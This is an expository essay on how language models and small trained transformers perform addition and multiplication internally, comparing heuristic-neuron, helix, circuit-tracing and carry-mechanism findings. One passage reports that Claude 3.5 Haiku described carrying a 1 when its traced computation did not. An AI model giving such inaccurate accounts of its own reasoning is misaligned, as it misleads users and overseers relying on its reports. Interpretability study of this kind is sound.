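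People face the same difficulty when they add on a slide rule with even markings by laying one length after another, because the answer is only as accurate as their reading of the scale. They avoid it by using digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark remark that decimal digits are also a helix of this kind, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The last digit of 36 gives its position on a circle of ten, and the last two digits give its position on a circle of a hundred. On this view GPT-J's representation is less foreign than the word "trigonometry" suggests, although carrying has no obvious counterpart in it.

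The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 per cent. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the low answers, such as 85 for 36 + 59. If they did, low answers would be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They attribute the mistakes to the last stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. This agrees fairly well with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that wrong answers in Llama3-8B came with slightly weaker support for the right one.

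### One mechanism at two scales

The findings of the two papers may be compatible, even though their titles contradict each other. One team labelled neurons by the problems that activate them, and the other described the overall shape of the states that neurons read and write. A neuron that responds to a remainder of 2 after division by 5 could count as a heuristic in the first description and as part of a circle in the second.

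The clearest evidence for this comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026). They studied Llama3.1-8B, the model that had fitted the Clock least well, and found 28 neurons in one layer that matter greatly for addition. The model also uses nearly all of them to work out hours, days and months. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

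The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow that points in its own direction on a circle, and the neuron's activation sets the arrow's length. When the model works out the time four hours after 18:00, the arrows of the period-5 group add up to an arrow pointing to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-2 group has one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Switching off just those two neurons moved probability from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers.

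Each of these neurons looks like an entry on Nikankin and colleagues' list, but together they place the sum on several circles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's account requires. Premise 4 is false of these 28 neurons because the direction in which each one writes only makes sense in relation to the others in its group. But 28 neurons in one layer are few compared with the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues labelled in a closely related model. When only the 28 were left working, most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the set is probably missing some neurons that track size.

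Feucht and colleagues also suggest where the missing multiplication might be. In Llama models, each neuron takes two readings of the state, passes one through a fixed curve, and multiplies the result by the other. If one reading depends on the first number and the other on the second, this gives the product the Clock needs. About 17 of the 28 neurons behaved like this on hours, days and months. On plain sums, however, both readings of every neuron mixed the two numbers, so this remains a hypothesis. It also can't explain GPT-J, whose neurons take only one reading. They would have to get products indirectly, perhaps by squaring a sum, as Gromov's neurons do.

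In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama3-8B for neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds digit, and copied one such set from one sum into another. Copying the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231, for example, should change the answer from 578 to 573. Over 200 pairs of problems, the intended change happened in 51 per cent of cases for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. The sets cover about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer on average, so this intervention is less precise than switching off 28 neurons.

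In a small follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues plotted the strongest neurons in each set and found rules like those on Nikankin and colleagues' list, each in the set for the relevant digit. A neuron for even results belonged to the units set, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds set. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are parts of digit-by-digit circuits, not an alternative to them. Their main experiments avoided carries. When they copied in the units set from a sum with a carry, the units digit usually changed but the tens digit did not go up, so the model must handle the carry somewhere else, and these circuits are only part of a method of addition.

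### Other notations and other models

If the heuristics were memories of particular strings of text, they should depend on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem as code or as a story but failed it in symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this repaired more than 97 per cent of the failures, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

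The repair is less impressive than it sounds because these neurons are in the later layers, where the model forms its answer, so copying them from a successful run partly means copying the answer. It is still good evidence that the model doesn't keep separate arithmetic for each format, and that the neurons respond to numbers more than to wording. The neurons' rule types were less stable across formats than the neurons themselves. Only 53.9 per cent of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. This gives some support to the worry that the rule types partly reflect the choices of the people who defined them.

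*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found an unusual kind of carry in Qwen3-4B when the model added three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B writes one digit per forward pass, starting from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. For example, the columns of 123 + 392 + 136 add up to 5, 14 and 11. The 14 tens and 11 units are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, and the whole part, 1, is the carry into the hundreds.

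Wen and colleagues found that the model's states vary smoothly with this quantity, as if the network estimated 1.51 and then rounded down. Mistakes were most common when the quantity was close to a whole number, where a small error changes the carry. A simple model with random noise of about 0.05 fitted the error rates well. When they pushed states along the direction in which the quantity grows, the digit changed, and a smaller push was enough for states already near a threshold.

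Range rules with blurred edges would also fail most often near those edges, so the pattern of mistakes alone doesn't rule out heuristics. But here one quantity predicts where mistakes occur across more sums than the researchers could ever list, and adding a carry to a column total is close to the schoolbook method. The model reads each digit separately, which Nikankin and colleagues had said might lead to a different conclusion.

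The helix doesn't carry over to every model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in a model's state that control its answer, and measured how much of that control came from the directions most closely aligned with waves. These directions recovered 84 per cent of the effect in Llama3.1-8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds that models can have similar wave-like representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in what those representations let them do. A helix in a model's states is therefore weak evidence of a Clock unless experiments also show how the model uses it.

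A model may also contain both kinds of mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about a different task. It defines a heuristic by the structure of the task instead of by the activity of neurons, so a model uses a heuristic if an incomplete rule predicts its answers better than the correct rule does. By this definition, GPT-J might use a heuristic on the sums it gets wrong, whatever its neurons do, and Llama3.1-8B would rarely use one on sums below 200.

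### If every computation is a set of heuristics

Some people go further and hold that any computation is just a large enough set of heuristics. Each neuron does something simple and local, later layers build on the results of earlier ones, and with enough neurons a network can reproduce any behaviour, including what we would call reasoning. On this view, Nikankin and colleagues found what anyone would find by looking closely enough at any network.

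The view's main weakness is that no observation could count against it, because enough simple rules can imitate any procedure. It also removes the contrast between heuristics and algorithms that the argument against algorithms needs. A pocket calculator consists of logic gates, each of which follows a rule with four cases and none of which determines a sum by itself. If that makes its arithmetic a bag of heuristics, then a system can have both a bag of heuristics and an algorithm, and premises 3 and 4 no longer support the conclusion.

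The view becomes testable if its defenders limit what counts as a heuristic. They might require that each rule make sense without the others in its layer. Each logic gate in a calculator would pass that test, although a list of millions of them would explain very little about the calculator. The period-5 neurons in Llama3.1-8B would arguably fail it, since each acts as an arrow on a circle and contributes to a sum only in combination with the other arrows.

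A set of rules can still meet or fail the standard in Premise 1, because some rules carry over to new numbers and others don't. A rule about the last digit applies to 436 + 59 just as it does to 36 + 59. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply when the result is 495, and a model that depends on such rules needs new ones for every new range. GPT-J seems to have this problem. Its representation changes abruptly at 100. It got 80.5 per cent of sums right for numbers up to 99, but Nikankin and colleagues measured 23 per cent for numbers up to 300. The two teams worded their prompts differently, which may account for part of the drop. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent right on the larger range.

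## How inexact parts can give an exact sum

One objection to calling a language model's arithmetic an algorithm is that parts of it are only estimates. Someone who has worked out that 36 + 59 is about 92 hasn't added the numbers yet. A method that relies on estimates may seem to give the right answer only by luck.

An ordinary watch combines an estimate with an exact reading. The hour hand shows roughly what time it is, and few people could read it to the minute. The minute hand is exact but doesn't show which hour it is. Together they give the exact time, as long as the reader's estimate from the hour hand is off by less than half an hour. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way.

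### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues studied this sum with the tracing method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It uses a second, much larger set of units, called features, trained to imitate the model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and most respond to something a person can name. The researchers can then trace which features activate which others for a given prompt, and test the result by changing features in the real model.

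One path for 36 + 59 is approximate. A feature for "add something near 57", which 59 is close enough to activate, leads to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". That feature leads to one for "the sum is near 92". Another path handles the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". In the last layers, both paths raise the logit of 95. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. None of the paths carries a 1, although the model's output described doing so when the researchers asked how it got the answer.

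The features for pairs of digits are there for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second add up to more than a threshold. Write f(a) and g(b) for these contributions, with the threshold already subtracted, so that the feature is active when f(a) + g(b) is positive. Suppose one feature could detect a sum of 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

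[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right is too, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or 2 + 4, which is 6. The network therefore can't get from two separate numbers to a property of their sum in one step, and the features for pairs provide the step in between.

To check that the paths are separate, Ameisen and colleagues reversed features, which means setting them to the negative of their usual activation. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but barely changed the estimate, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91. Reversing the approximate features for either number disrupted the estimate but not the last digit. The researchers advise against reading much into the digits of these wrong answers. If the model had simply added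 the remaining digit to itself, it would have answered 98 in the first case, but 92 rather than 91 in the second.

They conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". This describes the individual features well. Whether their combination could still be a correct method of addition is a mathematical question.

### When the answer is certain to be right

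Let s be the true sum and e the estimate. Suppose the last digit is exact and e is less than 5 away from s. The method is to choose the number closest to e that has the right last digit.

This always gives s. Any other number c with the same last digit is at least 10 away from s. Since the estimate e is less than 5 away from s, it must be more than 5 away from c, so it is closer to s.

For 36 + 59, the candidates ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105. An estimate of 92 is 7 away from the first, 3 from the second and 13 from the third, so the answer is 95. An estimate of 89 would give 85, and an estimate of exactly 90 would leave a tie between 85 and 95. When the estimate is off by more than 5 but less than 15, the answer is wrong by exactly 10, even if the last digit is correct.

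A person could use this method on paper by rounding both numbers to the nearest multiple of 5, adding the rounded numbers, and taking the number closest to that sum that has the right last digit. For 32 + 47, the rounded sum is 30 + 45 = 75, the right last digit is 9, and the closest number ending in 9 is 79. Rounding a whole number to the nearest 5 changes it by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4, and the method works for every pair of whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest 10 isn't accurate enough. It turns 34 + 34 into 60, and the closest number ending in 8 is 58 instead of 68.

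The rounding method still contains an addition, 30 + 45, but the explanation isn't circular, because a network can do this addition roughly by adding two quantities that grow with the size of the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that adding along a line in GPT-J is too imprecise to give exact sums. But a line that can't separate 94 from 95 could still be precise enough for the estimate.

A network adds up scores rather than picking the closest candidate directly, which introduces a second condition. Suppose the estimate gives each candidate 10 points minus its distance from 92. Then 92 gets 10 points and 95 gets 7, so the last-digit path must add more than 3 points to every number ending in 5, or the model will answer 92. With this scoring, a bonus of 5 is enough whenever the estimate is less than 5 off.

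### Whether the model meets the condition

On 36 + 59, the estimate is apparently close enough for the last digit to determine the sum. The estimate in the traced path is 3 away from the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature for the pair 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. The rest of the network had therefore narrowed the sum down to a range of fewer than ten numbers, at most one of which could end in 5.

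This is one of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. To show that the condition holds for all of them, someone would have to measure the estimate's largest error and check that the last-digit path never fails or is outweighed by other paths. A label like "near 92" isn't enough to show this, because the feature responds to a range of sums and the estimate combines several overlapping ranges. Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of features, connected in the same way, when they looked across all 10,000 sums. The model therefore probably uses these paths generally, but this finding doesn't show how large the error can get.

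In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, an earlier study of another model, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) read off the model's best answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right number, and later layers corrected it using remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. An error of up to 10 is twice what the proof allows, so the later layers would also have to improve the estimate, or the model would sometimes be wrong by exactly 10.

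Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J often misses by exactly 10, which is the mistake the proof predicts when the estimate is poor but the last digit is right. However, a model that works out each digit separately would also miss by 10 whenever its tens digit was off by one. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Errors of 100 are hard to explain by a poor estimate, which should produce errors of 20 and 30 much more often. They fit better with a model that works out each digit separately, and Baeumel and colleagues could change the hundreds digit in Llama 3 8B while the tens and units mostly stayed the same. So a correct last digit in a wrong answer is weak evidence for the combination of estimate and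 last digit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The tracing method has limits too. The features for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduce the model's MLPs with an error of about 22 per cent, and the graphs don't show how attention selects what to copy. The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on GPT-2 Small, a much older model, using a task with a known mechanism, which was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that the method found relevant features, but that one of the most influential promoted late years regardless of the starting year, including 62 when the starting year ended in 90. The neurons that earlier researchers had identified did respond to the starting year. This is a reason to trust the experiments on Claude itself more than the labels in the graph.

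### The same feature in other texts

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One observation started at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict the end time, minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by $8,970 a month, at the point where a figure beginning with 35 followed $26,880.

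Its most surprising use is in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When a citation gave the volume number, the model predicted the year with five of the features it uses for plain sums and with features for when the journal was founded. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. We would expect this change if the feature does the same job here as in a plain sum, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

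The model can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. In (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but when the text shows that a multiplication follows, those features also activate others that lead to 27. The model must first recognise that a text calls for addition and find the numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this.

### Months as ordinary sums

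Llama-3.1-8B reuses its addition even more widely. Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. They had first considered whether it moves halfway round a circle, as the Clock would, because it represents the months on a circle of twelve. The 28 neurons in layer 18 that do much of its ordinary addition also add the 8 and the 6.

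For 6 + 8, these neurons separately find the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the research for general readers, compares this to a residue number system. The comparison is imperfect because 2, 5 and 10 share factors, so the three remainders together determine only the last digit. To distinguish 14 from 24 or 94, the model also needs its circles with longer periods, up to 100. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on these circles, so they locate the sum only approximately, while the circles with shorter periods determine the last digit. The proof above therefore also applies here for sums below 100.

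Feucht and colleagues tested their account by copying a small part of the model's state, 24 to 32 directions out of 4,096, from one question to another:

- Copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum should make the model answer 14. The predicted number came out in over 60 per cent of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are included, and the model never answered with a month.
- Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months should make it answer February. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own.
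- Switching off the 28 neurons should damage both tasks. Accuracy on months fell from 81 to 37 per cent for questions that add up to a year, and accuracy on weekdays and hours also fell sharply.

The periods found in these neurons help explain the answers that were 100 too high. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on each corresponding circle. Distinguishing the two numbers would require separate information about size, which is rarely needed to add months.

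The model's mistakes also suggest that it works in two separate steps. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of the time when the sum was higher. Yet when Feucht and colleagues copied from questions it had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum (here 30) came out in 63 per cent of cases. In many of these failures, the model had added correctly and then converted the sum into the wrong month.

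They had less success controlling the circles directly. They set all the circles to a new sum, for example from 7 to 6 in "four months after March", which should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, and it largely failed for some questions, such as three months after January. An intervention that large may override parts of the network that would usually matter, so this is weaker evidence than the copying experiments. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues also don't claim to understand how the model numbers the weekdays, as some results make sense only if Monday is 5 and others only if Saturday is 0.

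In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B by training it to place the starting month and the number of months to add more precisely on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training never rewarded correct answers, but accuracy on questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent. Ordinary training on the answers achieved 71.9 per cent and also made these circles more regular, although it did not target them.

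The circles are clearly a useful target for training, but the study doesn't show that sharpening them corrected the answers. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must have changed something else that mattered. We would expect this if the original model often had the right sum already but failed to convert it into the right answer.

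### What reuse is evidence of

If Llama-3.1-8B had memorised its answers about months separately from its sums, switching off neurons for sums would not affect the months, and a state copied from 6 + 8 could not produce February. Reuse therefore rules out separate lists. Goodfire suggests that training favours reuse because a network has limited weights for everything it learns. Reuse can also help predict a model's performance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a circuit located in advance to predict which individual problems a model will solve in another format.

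But reuse across tasks doesn't rule out a lookup table, because a network could consult one stored list of 10,000 sums for citations, months and plain sums alike. Naganna and colleagues still call the neurons that symbols, code and stories share "heuristic neurons". Even Feucht and colleagues' description of the months task includes two tables, one that turns months into numbers and one that turns numbers back into months.

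As the objection says, use in many tasks doesn't establish a general method, but use on many different numbers is better evidence. Unlike a row in a stored list, the feature for 6 and 9 helps with 200 of the 10,000 sums, because it responds whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A complete set of such features needs to cover only 100 pairs of digits, however long the numbers are, as does the memorised table in schoolbook addition. The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also respond to more than one number each. For example, one with a period of 10 responds to both 06:00 and 16:00.

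The estimate is harder to defend as an algorithm. A feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" covers only a small range of sums, so larger numbers need new features. If a network stored rough totals for numbers rounded to the nearest 5, it would need 441 entries for numbers below 100 and about 40,000 for numbers below 1,000. This table would be far smaller than a full one, but it would grow just as fast. A network could avoid this growth by representing each number as a quantity proportional to its size and adding the two quantities, although its precision would still limit how large the numbers could be. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like the stored entries. If they are, its method for estimating the sum works only over the range those features cover, even though its method for the last digit is general.

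## Correct on which inputs

Anyone who asks whether a correct but unhuman procedure is an algorithm takes for granted that the procedure is correct. Researchers use that word for at least four different findings:

- The network is right on every input in a finite range.
- It is right on nearly all the inputs in a sample.
- It is right on longer numbers than those it saw in training.
- Someone has proved that it is right.

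Testing every input is possible only for small ranges. The Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues trained got all 3,481 sums modulo 59 right. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and it got about 200 wrong.

For larger ranges, researchers have to test a sample. There are 10 billion sums of two five-digit numbers, counting numbers that start with zeros. Suppose a network gets a million random ones right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) to the power of a million, which is still 2.5 per cent when p is 3.69 in a million. So a perfect sample is compatible with about 37,000 wrong answers among the 10 billion.

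Random samples also contain few of the hardest sums. Two random digits add up to exactly 9 in 10% of cases and to 10 or more in 45%. In a ten-digit sum, a carry that starts in the units column and passes through nine columns that each add up to 9 occurs about once in two billion sums. A network could fail on every sum of this kind and still get a perfect score on a million random ones.

### Networks that learn to carry

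Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums, with one token for each digit. Its training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, too few for memorisation to explain its success on new sums. It learned something close to the schoolbook method. For each middle digit of the answer, one attention head adds the two digits in that column and keeps the last digit. A second head checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds to exactly 9, and a third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. Quirke and Barez think the MLP then looks up the answer digit in a stored table of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, though they did not test this.

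Like Qwen3-4B, the network writes the leading digit first, so it has to anticipate carries. Looking two columns ahead is usually enough, as in 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column whose digits add to 9. In 445 + 555 the carry passes through two of these columns, and the network is unreliable on such sums. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and confirmed it by experiment.

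This weakness may explain nearly all the mistakes this kind of network makes. In a five-digit sum, a carry that passes through at least two 9s can start in any of three columns, with a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 for each, or 1.35 per cent in total. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) later reported on a one-layer network of the same design that missed 1.26 per cent of a million test questions.

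In the later study, Quirke and colleagues aimed for fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. They added a second layer and filled much of the training data with edge cases such as 55555 + 44446, where a carry from the units travels through the whole number. Adding edge cases alone had not been enough for the one-layer network. Of their 46 networks, which added, subtracted or did both, 29 met the target. A two-layer network for five-digit sums made no mistakes in a million questions, one for 12-digit sums made three, and one for 14-digit sums made 199.

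The accurate networks classify columns much as a carry-lookahead adder does, but they work from the left, so whether a column that adds up to 9 produces a carry stays uncertain until something is known about the column to its right. For 555 + 448, the first two columns are uncertain and the last produces a carry, so all three columns carry and the answer starts with 1. Quirke and colleagues inferred this method from the networks, then tested it in detail on four of them. When they patched in activations that changed only the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 parts and held the rest at their averages, which preserved 94 per cent of its accuracy on addition. When they kept 48 parts chosen at random instead, accuracy fell to zero.

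This method gives the right answer to every sum, so if the 12-digit network uses it, the network's three mistakes must come from how it executes the method. The one-layer network, by contrast, uses a method that doesn't cover long cascades.

The two-layer networks in Kruthoff (2024), *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, resemble the schoolbook method even more closely. Kruthoff trained them on sums below 1,000, and they reached perfect accuracy. The first layer adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer works out where a carry belongs, and the last MLP adds the carried 1. In one network, switching off about 86 neurons in that MLP left sums without carries correct but made all the others wrong by exactly the missing 1.

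A humanlike procedure can be less reliable than an unhuman one. Quirke and Barez's network adds digit by digit and carries, yet it fails on a whole class of sums, while the networks that add angles modulo 59 get every sum right. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the modulo 59 networks have only 3,481 sums to learn, and Quirke and Barez's has 10 billion. But the more accurate carrying networks are no more like a pupil, since few people leave a column "uncertain" and come back to it.

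### Longer numbers than in training

After training on three-digit sums, Kruthoff's networks got only 10 to 15 per cent of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data made them almost perfect at that length, and Kruthoff found the same carrying steps inside them. In a footnote, Kruthoff admits that "algorithm" is a loose description of the original networks because their method doesn't extend to longer numbers without such examples.

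Finding the right digits may be harder for a network than adding them. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* attributes much of transformers' poor arithmetic to their failure to track each digit's position in a long number. It proposes attaching a marker to each digit that gives its position. A person who adds two forty-digit numbers without lining them up may also lose their place, even if they know the method well.

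Success on longer numbers is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a method of addition directly into the weights of small language models. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but the finished models answered every test sum correctly for numbers of up to 30 digits. A model trained in the usual way on the same data became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

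Yet the agent itself reported that the method can fail when a sum has a run of 5 to 8 neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. The test had 3,000 sums, 100 at each length. If they were random, there was less than a one-in-three chance that any of them contained a run of even five such columns. The agent could identify this limit, which the test did not reveal, because it knew how the method worked.

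### Proofs of correctness

When a range is small enough, checking every input proves how accurate a network is on that range. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network could make the proof shorter. Instead of adding, their 151 small transformers had to report the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs.

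These networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to most. Gross and colleagues used more or less of this explanation in different proofs, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy:

| What the proof relies on | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
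| Separating the network into its main paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Each part of a network contains small irregularities that nobody can explain. These do little harm in practice, but unless a proof establishes how they combine, it must allow for the possibility that they all push towards the wrong answer. A network that is nearly always right can therefore get a low guarantee because the explanation is incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to assess how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

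*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reached a stronger result for addition by limiting what the network sees. An ordinary computer program sets out the sum in columns and shows a small model one column at a time, as two digits and any carry. The model returns a digit, the new carry and the next operation, and remembers nothing between steps. Column addition then gives it only 242 different inputs. Multiplication, division and the other procedures bring the total to 2,446.

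Mohsenvand checked the model on every view and found it right on all of them. Mohsenvand also proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that being right on every view makes the model right on sums of any length. The right answer's smallest lead was 3.02 logits, for 5 + 6 without an incoming carry, so an error of less than 1.51 in each logit could not change any of the model's outputs.

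The guarantee covers the model's steps. An outside program arranges the columns, chooses where the model looks next and stores the results, and Mohsenvand did not prove in Lean that the program does this correctly. The schoolbook method therefore belongs to the model and the program together, much as it would if a teacher pointed to each column and a pupil filled in the digits.

Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee for a model that reads its own earlier steps, as most language models do when they write out their working. For any such set, the proof constructs a network that passes every test but fails on a longer calculation, because one of its attention heads favours a wrong answer more strongly as the text gets longer. Such a network may never arise in ordinary training, but right answers alone can't rule it out, so someone would have to examine the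 weights.

### Long sums in large language models

In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave several leading language models 100 random addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Accuracy did not fall steadily, however. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

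Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, it might treat 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456 and answer 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 answers. In a close-carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

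Close-carry errors and misaligned numbers accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

Newer models are much better. In October 2026, Mohsenvand published a comparison on 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A user could not have told GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers from its right ones without checking.

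Neither study measures what a model can do in a single forward pass. A model needs many passes just to write a 100-digit answer, and in Mohsenvand's comparison the models could produce up to 32,768 tokens for each problem. The scores therefore measure a longer process than the one that gives 95 for 36 + 59, and the model may also use a different method.

### Why standard training failed at multiplication

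A network can also fail because training never found a method that the network could have carried out. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, where each example contains only a question and its answer, a two-layer network got less than 1 per cent of the products right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

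The two-layer network did get about 81 per cent of the individual digits right, but its mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the answer. If they had been independent and equally likely in every position, about 19 per cent of its eight-digit answers would have been right (0.81⁸). The network learned the first digit and the last two quickly, and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds. Those are hard because each depends on many products of single digits. The thousands digit, for instance, needs four such products and a carry that depends on six others.

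Either of two changes to the training solved the problem without adding layers. In the first, the examples initially included the written working, and the researchers removed it in stages until only the question and answer were left. The resulting two-layer network got all 1,000 test products right. In the second, they rewarded the network for also predicting the running total behind each digit, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy.

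Bai and colleagues then examined the network that had learned from disappearing steps. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the results needed for each digit of the answer. This plan is roughly how people do long multiplication, but the network's notation is unhuman because it represents digits by waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

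*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line. If they are arranged in a grid so that each step needs only nearby cells, a network with 321 parameters is enough. Fair comparisons between methods therefore have to account for the layout. Pupils also find long multiplication much harder if they aren't allowed to write the partial products under one another.

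### Slips, missing steps and patchworks

Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models have an algorithm for arithmetic, partly because the models get some problems wrong, which a robust procedure would not do. If applied generally, this standard would mean almost nobody has an algorithm for addition. A pupil who answers 85 to 36 + 59 may know column addition but have forgotten to carry the 1. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in the 1960s between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says, which can be affected by tiredness or distraction.

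A network's mistakes can be treated as slips only if there is independent evidence that it is competent. Pupils provide such evidence when they catch their slips on checking their work, or make fewer of them when given more time. Repeating a network's forward pass can't provide it, because the answer will be the same. But the network's mistakes across many different sums can still resemble slips, and their pattern is informative.

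If a network uses a sound method but carries it out imprecisely, its mistakes should occur at the delicate steps, whatever the numbers are, and the other steps should still be right. If each delicate step fails independently with probability p, a sum with n of them is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, the network would correctly answer 90 per cent of sums with five such steps, 74 per cent of those with 15 and 55 per cent of those with 30.

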